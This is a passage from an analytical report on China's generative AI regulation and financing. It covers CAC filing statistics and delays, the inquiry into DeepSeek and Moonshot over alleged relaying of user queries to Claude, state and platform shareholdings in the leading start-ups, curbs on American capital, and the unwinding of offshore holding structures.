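Many products skip this procedure because they use a model that someone else has already filed. The hospital in the earlier example needs only a registration if it connects its public chatbot to Baidu's filed service through an API (the interface by which one program calls another). The local cyberspace office handles registrations on its own. The hospital would need a filing if it instead ran a version of Baidu's model that it had retrained on clinical questions. In either case, it receives a number to display.

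The CAC publishes its counts of filings and registrations together, roughly every two months. China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) gives the figure for March 2025. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the totals for the end of that year, which include 446 filings and 330 registrations completed during 2025. The regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert has two entries titled *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). One covers January and February 2026, and the other adds 72 filings and 49 registrations for March and April. The business newspaper 第一财经 (Yicai) reported the July and August figures in *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). Subtracting them from the article's totals gives those for the end of June.

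| Date | Services filed | Applications registered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 | Calculated from MLex |
| March 31, 2025 | 346 | – | China Daily |
| December 31, 2025 | 748 | 435 | MLex |
| February 28, 2026 | 796 | 481 | Digital Policy Alert |
| April 30, 2026 | 868 | 530 | Calculated from Digital Policy Alert |
| June 30, 2026 | 988 | 598 | Calculated from 第一财经 |
| August 31, 2026 | 1,112 | 731 | 第一财经 |
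| October 31, 2026 | 1,245 | 955 | CAC |

Filings rose from about 37 a month in 2025 to about 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. Registrations have lately risen much faster. Local offices registered 68 applications in May and June and 224 in September and October. Since July, registrations have outnumbered new filings, so most newcomers to the lists now build on another company's model.

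Enforcement may explain part of the jump. On April 30, 2026, the CAC announced a campaign against abuses in AI applications, including failure to file or register. It published the first results on July 6, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration confirmed enforcement results of AI application investigation* (2026). Officials had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products. That is almost nine times the number of services and applications on the two lists at the time, although many of the 14,000 had broken other rules, such as those on labelling or harmful content. According to Merits & Tree, Huawei responded by having its app store check for filings. Such checks make it harder for small developers to launch first and file later, as they once could.

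### Why 988 filings did not mean 988 developers

The June total counts services, so it doesn't show how many models China has or how many companies can build one. By Qian's count, China Telecom had filed five models by November 2025, China Mobile three, and the computer maker Inspur seven. Those three state-linked companies accounted for 15 entries without adding a family of frontier models.

Fine-tuned models also count, like the hospital's retrained chatbot. Other examples are CivilGPT, from Tongji University's college of civil engineering, and a model for legal questions involving China and South-East Asia, from a government information centre in Guangxi. Their developers did not need to pre-train anything, but the public list does not distinguish these models from those built from scratch.

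The lists, however, show little of the work at the frontier. DeepSeek released V3, R1, V3.1 and V3.2 within about a year, and Alibaba and Moonshot released models at a similar pace, but Qian found that the DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi families each have only one entry. Few developers have ever refiled after an update, although the CAC can amend an existing entry, as it did once in September and October 2026. The count therefore overstates the number of independent developers and understates the number of models. With one entry each, the ten active frontier laboratories on Tech Buzz China's list would make up about 1 percent of the June total.

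The list has moved far from frontier development and now includes services that run on phones. On July 15, 2026, the CAC announced seven of these, from Apple, Samsung, Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO, vivo and Nubia, in a notice that 新浪科技 reprinted as *关于发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026). A phone has room only for a small model. ModelBest, a Chinese supplier of such models, announced a deal with Samsung that same week. ModelBest's latest text model has one billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Moonshot's Kimi K3. Nubia's entry includes the name of ByteDance's Doubao, which suggests that it belongs to a model family already on the list.

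### Who files

Qian's study is the most detailed analysis of the registry. It covers more than 6,000 records up to November 2025, from two datasets. One lists filed and registered generative AI services, which Qian divides into models a company developed or fine-tuned and existing models it only deployed. The other lists algorithm filings for "deep synthesis", the official term for software that generates text, images, sound or video. The CAC's lists contained fewer than 1,200 services and applications at the end of 2025, so most of the 6,000 records must be algorithm filings. A single app may have several of these filings.

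Private companies have led both development and deployment in every year since 2023. Qian does not give their overall share, but describes state bodies as secondary, though increasingly active. State bodies mostly use AI for narrow tasks. Public hospitals had deployed five medical assistants, and state-controlled banks seven customer-service assistants. The private filers range from Alibaba to the education company TAL, and include a few foreign firms such as Tesla. Qian concludes that AI development in China is a "free-for-all" rather than centrally planned.

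The registry supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. It is good evidence that the state does not reserve public AI services for its own companies. It is weak evidence about central direction of the frontier, because it has no information on who gets chips or capital and leaves out military work and internal use. Counting entries also gives a tutoring company's homework helper the same weight as DeepSeek. The state could back two or three frontier developers while a thousand small services continued to file, and the counts would look much the same. Qian, who built partly on earlier work by the consultancy Trivium China, also warns that the datasets are not perfectly clean.

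The study is stronger on local government. Five provincial-level areas (Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Jiangsu and Zhejiang) account for more than 80 percent of development and deployment. In more recent official figures, Beijing had 325 filed services by October 28, 2026, according to 千龙网's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026), and Guangdong had 230 two weeks later, according to 第一财经's *广东省新增3款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026). Together they had about 45 percent of the national total.

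These places have talent and money, and many of them pay companies to file. Dozens of cities offer one-time rewards of 500,000 to 5 million yuan per filing. Xuhui, a district of Shanghai, raised its reward from 2 million yuan to 5 million between 2023 and 2025. Five million yuan is about $715,000, which is more than the roughly $535,000 MiniMax reported spending on rented computing power to train its M1 reasoning model. MiniMax's figure excludes the pre-training of the underlying model. Hangzhou offers 50 million yuan for foundation models trained on more than 10 billion tokens. Baidu's latest base model used more than 3,000 times as many, so a company can qualify with a model far from the frontier.

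Local officials cite the number of filed models as a sign of innovation, so they have another reason to want more. In January 2026 the Beijing Municipal Government celebrated having more than 200 filed models, by its count 30 percent of the national total (*Beijing Ranks First Nationwide*, 2026). Some of the growth in the number of filings must come from companies that filed, or chose where to file, because a city offered them money.

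### Does filing keep developers out?

The direct cost of filing is unlikely to stop a frontier developer. Preparing a few thousand questions and checking a few thousand items of data costs little compared with pre-training, and a city may pay back more than the company spent. Small firms that build on other companies' models have less money, but they can use the lighter registration procedure.

Delay matters more, because the wait can last as long as a model stays current. Qian found that filing usually takes two to five months for a newly developed model and two to three months for deploying an existing one, though cases vary widely. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and had replaced it by November. Beijing's officials say they have cut the average to two months with "one-on-one" guidance for applicants, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2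 months* (2026).

This delay mostly affects newcomers. DeepSeek had to wait for its first filing, but it could then update its chatbot without waiting again. A new competitor has to finish its model before it can apply, and its established rivals may have released something better by the time it receives a filing number. This advantage for incumbents has been small in practice. Zhipu and MiniMax filed nearly a year before the other start-ups, according to Qian, but DeepSeek and Moonshot still caught up. The advantage could grow if models improve faster, because each month of waiting would then put a newcomer further behind.

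Of all the parts of the filing system, official discretion could most easily be used to limit the number of services. A company cannot launch its service until the CAC agrees, even though the word for filing, 备案, literally means putting something on record. The Interim Measures set no deadline for that decision, and the CAC publishes the names of services that pass but not the names of those that fail or the reasons. Some of its expectations are also vague, such as the mechanisms Yin and colleagues mention for promoting "positive energy", the official phrase for uplifting content. An official who wanted to hold back a particular company could ask for another round of tests without anyone outside knowing.

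There is little sign that officials have used this discretion to reduce the number of leading Chinese developers. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax all passed, though none was on the old "national team". The local offices that receive applications also have reasons to help applicants, including a share of the credit for completed filings. Beijing's internet office attended the city's February 2026 press conference, which reported 216 of them.

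Foreign models face more barriers in China than domestic ones. On July 31, 2023, two weeks before the measures took effect, a leading app store told developers it was removing nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services in China because they lacked the necessary licences. Yin and colleagues report that the CAC is still more cautious about products that depend on foreign software or servers, which lie outside Chinese jurisdiction and often lack the required content controls. Under TC260-003, issued in 2024, anyone building on a third party's base model must use one that has already been filed. American companies also have their own restrictions on China, so the filing system is only one of several barriers around the protected market that MERICS described.

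Foreign brands can still enter with a suitable product. Apple Intelligence and Samsung's Galaxy AI were in the July batch of phone services, and in November 第一财经 listed a notice extending Apple's filing to tablets and laptops. Their entry is as much an opportunity as a threat for Chinese model developers, because a foreign phone maker that needs an acceptable model can buy one from them, as Samsung did from ModelBest.

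### The inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot

The CAC can also act against a company after approving its service. Most ordinary enforcement affects small or unfiled products. The most serious case Yin and colleagues mention is the criminal prosecution of the founder of Alien Chat, a companion app, over pornographic content the app's AI generated. In September 2026 the regulator turned its attention to two of the country's best-known laboratories.

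Allegations by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, prompted the inquiry. On September 10 it published a 154-page report accusing seven Chinese developers (Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax, Xiaomi and SenseTime) of relaying their customers' requests to Claude and collecting the answers, which they could use for distillation. Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, calculates that the alleged traffic totaled roughly 190 million exchanges, including more than 151 million from Alibaba, about 23 million from Moonshot, and 12.1 million from DeepSeek within 14 days in July. According to Anthropic, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in one ten-day period, without telling its users.

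Twelve days later, The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported, citing people with knowledge of the matter, that the CAC had summoned all seven companies and then concentrated on two. Officials visited the offices of DeepSeek and Moonshot and questioned executives and staff, according to *媒体：中国调查深度求索与月之暗面数据安全问题* (2026), the Russian news agency Sputnik's summary of the Western reporting. The officials feared that sensitive data from the Chinese military, police and companies had reached an American firm, in breach of China's data security rules.

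Alibaba accounted for about four-fifths of the alleged traffic but was not the CAC's focus. Jing Yang, one of the two reporters on the story, wrote that DeepSeek and Moonshot drew attention because of the examples in Anthropic's report. The CAC seems to have cared much more about whose data left the country than about whether Chinese laboratories were copying an American model. US agencies had suggested on September 8 that such copying might be happening with Beijing's knowledge. The CAC's concern about data does not rule that out, because officials could have tolerated the copying and still been alarmed to learn that police data might be part of it.

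If Anthropic's account is right, the case also exposes a weakness in the filing system, because a filed chatbot can give answers from a model that the CAC has never reviewed. Users see the name and number of a Chinese model that has passed the safety tests, while the company secretly sends their questions to Claude. The practice came to light only through the logs of Anthropic, a foreign competitor. The assessment before launch could not have caught it, because the company can change the routing afterwards without altering anything that the public sees.

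The evidence for the inquiry is thin. Stan and Sputnik both relied on The Information's anonymous sources, so they do not independently confirm its account. As of September 22, the CAC had not decided on a penalty and neither company had commented publicly. The regulator can order a product's withdrawal without going to court, and even a few months' suspension would hurt Moonshot, which has no large platform of its own to fall back on. Moonshot was still competing at the frontier in November.

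## State investment and limits on foreign money

DeepSeek took no outside money in its first three years. By November 2026 its backers included a national AI fund, two of the three state telecom carriers, a state insurer and two state-controlled brokerages, but its founder, Liang Wenfeng, remained firmly in control. State investors also own parts of at least three of the other four leading start-ups. Beijing has been making it harder for American funds to invest alongside them.

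### How state money reaches a developer

The central government invests through national funds. The most important for AI is the National AI Industry Investment Fund, which started in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan, including money from the chip industry's Big Fund. Provinces, cities and districts run their own funds. State-controlled companies, such as China Mobile and the insurer China Life, also buy stakes. The National Council for Social Security Fund, which manages a national pension reserve, invests in private funds that back start-ups.

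These investors want different things. The pension reserve needs returns, a city government wants offices and tax revenue, and China Mobile can use a popular model to sell cloud services. Any total for "the state" combines their investments, although they may never have coordinated.

A shareholding can bring an economic interest, which is a claim on profits or on the proceeds if the company is sold. It can also bring votes on who sits on the board and whether to merge, and informal influence, which is the power to make requests that managers don't want to refuse. Officials can have that influence without owning shares, as the reported pressure on DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips suggests.

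The state can gain a lot of formal power from a small stake. In 2021 a state-owned company bought 1 percent of a ByteDance subsidiary in Beijing and received one of its three board seats.

### DeepSeek's June round

Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer, paid for all of DeepSeek's work until 2026, according to *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026). The Information reported that Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed DeepSeek and prompted it to raise money.

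In May, the Big Fund seemed likely to lead DeepSeek's funding round. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), a digest of Chinese press reports, described the negotiations and noted that this would be the fund's first public investment in a Chinese language-model company. But the fund did not lead the round. According to Jiang's *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (2026), Liang became the largest investor, with about 20 billion yuan of his own money, and the round valued DeepSeek at about 400 billion yuan ($59 billion).

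DeepSeek's second funding round raised about 51 billion yuan. 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, lists about 10 billion from Tencent, 5 billion from the battery maker CATL and its affiliates, and 980 million from the national AI fund. The online retailer JD.com, the games company NetEase and the venture firms Monolith and IDG Capital also took part.

Most of these investors accepted unusually weak terms. They put their money into a partnership that Liang runs, gave up their voting rights and agreed not to sell for five years unless DeepSeek went public sooner. The national AI fund was the exception, buying its shares directly. *Built and Owned* (2026), a study by the American corporate-data company WireScreen, describes the fund's stake as the only outside one with voting rights.

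The company register confirmed this structure in July. 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026) reported that the fund held 0.28 percent of DeepSeek and the partnership held 8.52 percent. Tencent owned more than a third of the partnership. The state had therefore supplied about 2 percent of the money and received the only vote Liang gave away.

This may be because the AI fund's own rules did not allow it to invest through such a structure, rather than because Beijing demanded a foothold. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) reports that a rule of this kind kept at least one state investor out of DeepSeek's next round.

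### The October round

DeepSeek raised twice as much four months later. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) reports that the target rose from 50 billion yuan to 100 billion, and that the company raised about 105.5 billion. The round valued DeepSeek at about 615.5 billion yuan, or $91.7 billion. Yicai calls it the largest venture financing by any Chinese AI firm.

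The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* first published the details of the funding round, which 东方财富网's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026) summarised in Chinese. People familiar with the round said DeepSeek doubled its target because of the rising price of Nvidia's best chips and fear that an AI bubble might burst. Tencent invested another 10 billion yuan. CATL and its chairman contributed 10 billion, twice as much as in June, and Monolith contributed 7.5 billion. The chipmaker SMIC, the memory chipmaker CXMT, the phone maker vivo, the carmaker Geely and the delivery company Meituan also joined the round.

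State investors supplied about 27 percent of the money in this round, compared with 2 percent in June. China Mobile, China Telecom, China Life and the brokerages CICC and Citic Securities each invested between 2 billion and 8 billion yuan, and the national AI fund contributed 1 billion. Over both rounds, state investors provided about 19 percent of the total and technology companies about 42 percent.

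DeepSeek has not published the terms, but the register supports much of the press account. On November 17 a new partnership, Hangzhou Chengyan, became a shareholder with 17.265 percent. Its 31 outside partners match the reported investors. Their registered contributions total only 3.44 billion yuan, so the register confirms how they divided the round but not its size. If Tencent, which holds 9.5653 percent of the partnership, did pay 10 billion yuan, the partners paid about 104.5 billion in all. Adding the AI fund's separate 1 billion gives the reported total of 105.5 billion.

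The 27 percent figure also looks right. The two carriers, the two brokerages, a fund linked to China Life and another involving CICC together hold about a quarter of the partnership. The exact share depends on whether one counts companies such as SMIC, which has large state shareholders.

The investors had little bargaining power. According to 杨's sources, some asked for better terms and learned that the terms were not negotiable. DeepSeek gave them little information about itself, but it vetted the backers of the funds that wanted to invest and rejected one that several venture firms had hoped to bring in.

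### What a 1.3 percent stake can decide

After the November change, DeepSeek had five main direct shareholders, whose stakes 川观新闻's *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地，DeepSeek前五大股东曝光* (2026) lists:

| Direct shareholder | Stake in DeepSeek | Whose money |
|---|---|---|
| Ningbo Cheng'en, a partnership | 49.70% | Mostly Liang's interest |
| Liang Wenfeng | 25.60% | His own |
| Hangzhou Chengyan, a partnership | 17.27% | October investors |
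| Hangzhou Chengli, a partnership | 7.04% | June investors |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 0.39% | The state |

China Mobile does not appear in the table because it owns part of Chengyan, which in turn owns part of DeepSeek. It supplied 7.6522 percent of Chengyan's money. Multiplying the two percentages gives its look-through stake in DeepSeek:

17.265% × 7.6522% ≈ 1.32%

The same calculation gives China Telecom a stake of about 0.5 percent. At the October valuation, China Mobile's stake is worth about 8 billion yuan. If DeepSeek paid out a billion yuan in dividends, China Mobile would be entitled to about 13 million yuan, before fees and taxes.

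The stake does not let China Mobile choose a director, block a merger, stop DeepSeek from publishing a model's weights or make it use a particular chip. 智东西's *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026) reports that the company Hangzhou Chengce manages both investor partnerships. Chengce contributed 0.0001 percent of Chengyan's money, but as managing partner it decides how Chengyan votes. Liang owns 99 percent of Chengce.

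Liang's own economic interest fell from the 81.6 percent that WireScreen calculated in August to about 67.4 percent, according to an estimate cited in IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026). His control barely changed. He directs his own shares and those of both investor partnerships, which together make up 49.9 percent. If he also directs Ningbo Cheng'en, as his large interest in it suggests, he controls every vote except the AI fund's 0.39 percent.

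The fund would lose any vote that Liang opposed, unless a side agreement gives it a veto. But as a direct shareholder, it has a legal right to see DeepSeek's accounts and the minutes of shareholders' meetings. Since the other investors receive so little information, this right may be more useful to the state than its vote.

State investors provided 19 percent of the money and received roughly 5 percent of DeepSeek, with almost none of the votes. They paid much more per share than Liang had paid when he founded the company. Their informal influence is harder to measure. DeepSeek has reason to stay on good terms with China Mobile because it needs data centres and customers, and China Mobile can offer both, including hundreds of millions of phone users, though it could do so without owning any shares.

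DeepSeek's planned stock listing will give officials more power over it than their shares do. The company has hired Citic Securities, one of its October investors, to prepare a listing on the Shanghai Stock Exchange's STAR Market, a board for technology companies. The June investors cannot sell before 2031 unless the listing goes ahead, which requires approval from the exchange and the securities regulator. Officials could therefore delay a payout to some of China's largest companies by asking DeepSeek for more documents.

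### The other four start-ups

WireScreen examined DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, StepFun and MiniMax. It calculated look-through stakes as in the China Mobile example, using each company's register as of August 6, 2026. The table gives its findings, with newer figures for DeepSeek.

| Developer | Founders' position | State interest | Tencent and Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Liang has about 67% of the economic interest and controls the votes | About 5%, including state companies (November) | Tencent about 4%, without votes |
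| Moonshot | Yang Zhilin holds 51.8% of the Beijing company | 18.1%, traced to 18 government bodies | Both, sizes unconfirmed |
| Zhipu | Eight shareholders acting together hold 30.2% | 4.9%, plus 3.5% held by Tsinghua University | Both |
| StepFun | New register not yet available | Shanghai funds and China Life; sizes unknown | Tencent |
| MiniMax | Yan Junjie held 22.7% of the shares in July; 72.1% of votes at listing | No figure | Alibaba 12.6%; Tencent a smaller stake |

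The state's stakes in Moonshot show up only when ownership is traced past the direct shareholders. None of the 13 direct shareholders of its Beijing company is a government body, but WireScreen found 18 government bodies behind them. The pension reserve has 7.4 percent, Shenzhen's finance bureau 2.7 percent, the central agency that supervises state enterprises 1.3 percent and the city government of Yangzhou 1 percent. The smallest stakes, of about 0.1 percent, belong to local offices.

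Nobody votes the total of 18.1 percent as a single block, and Yang holds a majority by himself. About two-fifths of the total belongs to a pension reserve whose job is to earn a return, and the rest is spread over 17 bodies in different places and at different levels of government. They invested through funds, whose managers normally decide how to vote.

The figure may also be too high because it covers only the Beijing company. According to Caixin's *China's Scrutiny of Offshore Listing Structure Clouds AI Firms' IPO Paths* (2026), Moonshot had raised $2.2 billion from Alibaba, Tencent, the venture firm HongShan and others through a parent company abroad. Counting investors who held shares only in the parent would lower the state's percentage of the whole business. Yang's stake in the Beijing company also fell from about 79 percent in April, according to Caixin, to 51.8 percent by August,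 so the company's ownership was changing quickly while WireScreen studied it.

Other choices in the method make the state's share look smaller. WireScreen counts state enterprises (4.5 percent of Moonshot), government guidance funds (3.6 percent) and state-linked insurers (1.8 percent) separately from the 18 bodies, and it warns against adding some of these categories together. Moonshot's 18.1 percent is therefore hard to compare with DeepSeek's 5 percent, which includes state companies and insurers.

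Zhipu's ownership figures are more reliable because they come from its prospectus. It listed in Hong Kong on January 8, 2026, a day before MiniMax. Although Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua, a public university, Tsinghua and government shareholders together hold only 8.4 percent of the company. StepFun probably has closer ties to the state. Shanghai city and district funds, China Life and Pudong Venture Capital invested in its January 2026 round. Its current ownership is unclear because it changed its legal form in April, and WireScreen was still waiting for the new shareholder register in August.

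WireScreen concludes that these five companies cannot be classed simply as private or state-owned, since all of them mix founders' money with other kinds of capital. None began as a state company. State investors generally arrived after the founders had shown they could build a competitive model, much as DeepSeek gained official recognition only after its success.

### Tencent and Alibaba as shareholders

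Tencent has invested in all five start-ups, and Alibaba in three of them (Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu). Both also train their own frontier models, so they are funding their competitors' research.

Both companies have good reasons to invest, partly because they rent out computing power and start-ups spend much of the money they raise on it. A stake also offers some protection against falling behind. If rivals overtook Tencent's own Hy models, Tencent would still own a share of whichever rival was ahead, and the relationship might help it put that rival's model into WeChat. Some of the internet companies in DeepSeek's October funding round plan to work with it commercially, according to Yang's sources.

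In most cases, Tencent's and Alibaba's stakes do not give them control. Tencent's stake in DeepSeek, counting both rounds, is about 4 percent and carries no votes. Alibaba is MiniMax's largest outside shareholder, but Yan's shares carry extra votes. Alibaba's influence over Moonshot is less clear, because reports have put its stake anywhere from the mid-teens to 36 percent and Moonshot has never confirmed a figure. Chinese company law requires a two-thirds majority for a merger or a change to a company's articles, so a shareholder with 36 percent of the votes could block either one. Alibaba also regards Moonshot's Kimi as the main domestic rival to its own models.

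WireScreen also reports that two of Tencent's founders, Pony Ma and Xu Chenye, have interests of 1.7 and 1.0 percent in DeepSeek, and describes these as personal interests in addition to the company's. That may be a misreading, because the two figures add up to 2.7 percent, close to the 2.8 percent that Tencent holds through its one-third share of the June partnership's 8.52 percent stake. Chinese internet companies often register their domestic subsidiaries in the names of founders, who hold the shares on the company's behalf, so WireScreen probably found Tencent's own stake under its founders' names. Its notes on method mention that such nominee arrangements can separate ownership from control.

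These overlapping stakes could either help keep the number of developers up or reduce it. A platform that owns part of several laboratories has less reason to drive them out of business. But it would be the natural buyer if one failed, and could then move that laboratory's staff into its own model team, as Alibaba did with staff from 01.AI. A merger between two start-ups with the same large shareholder would also be easier to arrange.

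### Is a "national team" forming?

In May 2026 the state-owned newspaper China Daily wrote that the "national team" was consolidating around "a select group of domestic AI champions". *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups* (Cheng, 2026) based this on investments in Moonshot by a Beijing city fund, a Shanghai state fund and China Mobile, and on talks for the Big Fund to lead DeepSeek's first funding round. The Big Fund did not end up leading the round, although the national AI fund, which has Big Fund money behind it, took a very small stake in DeepSeek.

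State investors put far more into DeepSeek in October, which made the description more accurate, but they have also backed its rivals. China Mobile owns part of both DeepSeek and Moonshot, and China Life's investment businesses have backed both DeepSeek and StepFun. Shanghai's state funds have backed StepFun, which is local, and Moonshot, which is in Beijing. An investor that wanted one company to absorb the others would have little reason to buy shares in several of them at rising prices.

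This spread of owners also makes a forced merger harder. To combine Moonshot with DeepSeek, Beijing would have to agree on a price with 18 government bodies on one side, a different group of state companies on the other, and two founders who control their own firms.

It is still fair to say that the state selects companies, since its money has gone mostly to those already near the front. Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, told China Daily that state investors also offer access to computing power, data and industrial partners. He expected China Mobile's stake to give Moonshot steadier computing resources and a route to hundreds of millions of users. Developers outside the favoured group would miss out on these benefits as well as the money. State investment will therefore most likely help several leaders pull away from the smaller laboratories.

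### Instructions on American money

Foreign venture funds were once the obvious alternative to state investors and domestic platforms. For two decades they financed much of China's technology industry, often with money from American pension funds and university endowments. That funding is now shrinking because of changes on both the foreign and Chinese sides.

On April 24, 2026, Bloomberg's *China to curb US investment in tech companies after Meta deal* reported that Chinese agencies, including the NDRC, had told several private technology firms in recent weeks to refuse American capital in funding rounds unless the government explicitly approved it. One source said Moonshot had received this guidance, and another said StepFun had. Regulators had also decided that ByteDance should not approve sales of existing shares to American investors without permission. Bloomberg's sources said the aim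 was to keep American investors out of sectors important to national security. Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent company with Chinese founders, had prompted the review.

The evidence for these instructions comes from anonymous sources. The NDRC, the commerce ministry and the three companies did not respond to Bloomberg, and no published rule contains the restriction. Later stories in other outlets mostly repeat Bloomberg's account and add no sources. In one of them, Reuters first wrote that regulators had "told" ByteDance about the limits, then corrected "told" to "decided on". The correction leaves open whether ByteDance had heard about the limits at the time.

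Two regulatory actions make the report more credible. On April 27, three days after the report appeared, the NDRC's investment-review office publicly blocked the Manus deal, showing that the agency was willing to stop American investment in AI. The securities regulator was also acting openly against the offshore companies through which most foreign funds invest.

The reported instruction is narrower than a ban, since it lets companies ask for approval and does not mention European, Middle Eastern or Asian investors. But a start-up rushing to close a funding round will probably avoid any fund whose money might be partly American, because it cannot know how long approval would take.

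Washington had already discouraged such investment with rules that took effect in 2025 and restrict American investment in Chinese AI, chip and quantum companies. The US Treasury also examined a $75 million funding round for Manus led that year by Benchmark, a Silicon Valley venture firm. An American fund that wants to invest in Moonshot may now need to satisfy both the US and Chinese governments, neither of which favors such investment.

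### The end of offshore holding companies

China limits foreign ownership in internet and telecom businesses. For more than 20 years, start-ups got around this with a structure called a variable interest entity (VIE). The founders set up a parent company, usually in the Cayman Islands, and foreign investors bought shares in it. Contracts gave the parent control of the restricted business in China and a claim on its profits, without ownership. To go public, the parent listed its shares in New York or Hong Kong. The web portal Sina pioneered the arrangement in 2000, and Alibaba and Tencent both used it, according to Caixin's *Why China Is Cooling on VIE Structures* (2026).

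Chinese regulators tolerated these structures without formally approving them and still have not banned them. But in March 2026, the China Securities Regulatory Commission said it had told some "red-chip" companies, which are registered abroad but have their business in China, to unwind their structures. Approvals had already become rare. By April 17, about three years after the filing system for overseas listings began, companies had made 470 filings, of which only 28 used a VIE. The design-software firm Manycore was the only company with a VIE to win approval in the first months of 2026.

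Lawyers and bankers quoted in ION Analytics' *Chinese regulators tighten red-chip IPOs control to close longstanding loopholes* attributed the tighter controls partly to Chinese authorities' inability to effectively supervise a parent company in the Caribbean. They said the authorities may also want to slow the flow of capital out of the country and discourage American funds from investing in strategic industries.

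StepFun was the first of the AI developers to move, and on April 3 it converted its Shanghai company into a joint-stock company, the legal form it needs to list shares directly. Its state investors were part of the reason. *Chinese AI startup StepFun to unwind offshore structure*, a Reuters report, cites two sources who said an onshore structure suited a company with so much state capital. Chinese state bodies need approval to invest abroad and must follow special procedures when they move assets, so holding shares in a Cayman company is awkward for them. State investment can therefore help push foreign investors out, even when no official asks them to leave.

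Moonshot had a harder job because so much of its funding had come through the offshore parent. Each investor had negotiated rights, such as when it could sell or demand its money back, and Moonshot had to renegotiate them. Caixin estimated that dismantling such a structure takes six to twelve months. Osawa, citing the Chinese outlet LatePost, reports in *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* that Moonshot went ahead and then filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing. In mid-November, Seyfferth (2026) wrote in *Moonshot AI löst vor dem Börsengang die Cayman-Holding auf* that the Cayman company was still being dissolved.

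DeepSeek raised its money directly in China, and Zhipu listed as a Chinese company. MiniMax, which went public before the tightening, is the only one of the five keeping a parent company abroad.

Foreign investors can still buy "H-shares", which are Hong Kong-listed shares in companies registered in mainland China. The regulator wants companies to sell these shares, according to the law firm Withers in *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground*. Moonshot has considered a $5 billion Hong Kong listing with Western banks among the organisers, and Constantin (2026) points out in *Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls* that American export controls restrict chips but not capital. Moonshot has also considered selling shares in Shanghai at the same time, partly because of a queue of companies waiting to list in Hong Kong, according to Ruberry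 (2026) in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing*.

Foreigners lose the position of an early investor. A venture fund that invested in a Cayman parent company could negotiate a board seat, a veto over a sale and a right to get its money back, and could enforce those rights outside China. A fund that buys H-shares on the exchange gets an ordinary vote, and it can invest only once the company is large enough to list.

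### Who replaces the foreign investors

So far, Chinese companies and private funds have filled more of the gap than the state has. Moonshot raised more than $3.9 billion between January and May 2026, with Meituan's venture arm leading its latest round. DeepSeek had no foreign investors to replace, and it raised more than twice as much from technology companies as from state investors. Domestic venture firms can also raise large sums. The fund Monolith used for its 7.5 billion yuan investment in October raised money from 13 listed companies, including the video site Bilibili, the drinks chain Mixue and the mining group Zijin.

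The risk of dependence differs from firm to firm. DeepSeek can turn investors away. Zhipu and MiniMax can sell more shares on the stock market, and in July MiniMax raised about HK$16 billion from a share placement and convertible bonds. StepFun looks the most likely to need state money because it has not yet listed and already relies on Shanghai's funds. Officials have also reportedly told it to refuse American money. Moonshot is in between. It has many kinds of investors, but several of the largest are platform companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, which sell competing models.

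Dependence on a platform could be the more serious problem for a young developer. Alibaba and Tencent can invest in a start-up, rent it computing power and sell its model on their clouds while also competing with it. A foreign venture fund had no competing model and did not need to please a ministry. It mainly wanted the start-up to grow until it could sell its shares, which usually meant helping the start-up stay independent. Chinese venture firms and industrial companies such as CATL can fill the same role, and the more of them invest, the less power any single platform has.

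A listing would reduce both kinds of dependence, but each needs official consent. The regulator currently has considerable power over Moonshot and StepFun, because their other sources of money have narrowed just as training has become more expensive. It could delay one company's listing while letting another go ahead. There is no evidence that it has done this to favour a particular developer.

The size of DeepSeek's October round may affect the number of competitors more than any of these rules do. DeepSeek raised about $15.8 billion, more than three times what Moonshot hopes to raise in Hong Kong. About $11.5 billion of that came from investors other than the state, so private money alone would have given DeepSeek a large lead.

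## Linking the country's computing centres

DeepSeek doubled its October funding target partly because Nvidia's best chips had become so expensive. Few other developers can raise that much money, so the others depend heavily on the price and supply of rented machines. Beijing is building a national computing network that links data centres across China so that users can send work to any of them. Officials could use it to give one developer more chips than any rival could get. They could also use it to rent idle machines cheaply to thousands of firms.

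### What "pooling" can mean

The network is often described as pooling computing power, which can mean running a marketplace, operating a shared cluster or spreading a single training run over several sites.

The network works as a marketplace that matches separate jobs with idle machines, and each job runs within a single data centre. Computing power cannot be transmitted like electricity, as People's Daily's *How is China Building a National Integrated Computing Power Network?* (2026) explains, so the network sends data and tasks to wherever chips are free. Remote surgery needs an immediate response, but film rendering and model training can wait. An animation studio near Hong Kong, for example, can send its rendering to a data centre in inland Guizhou.

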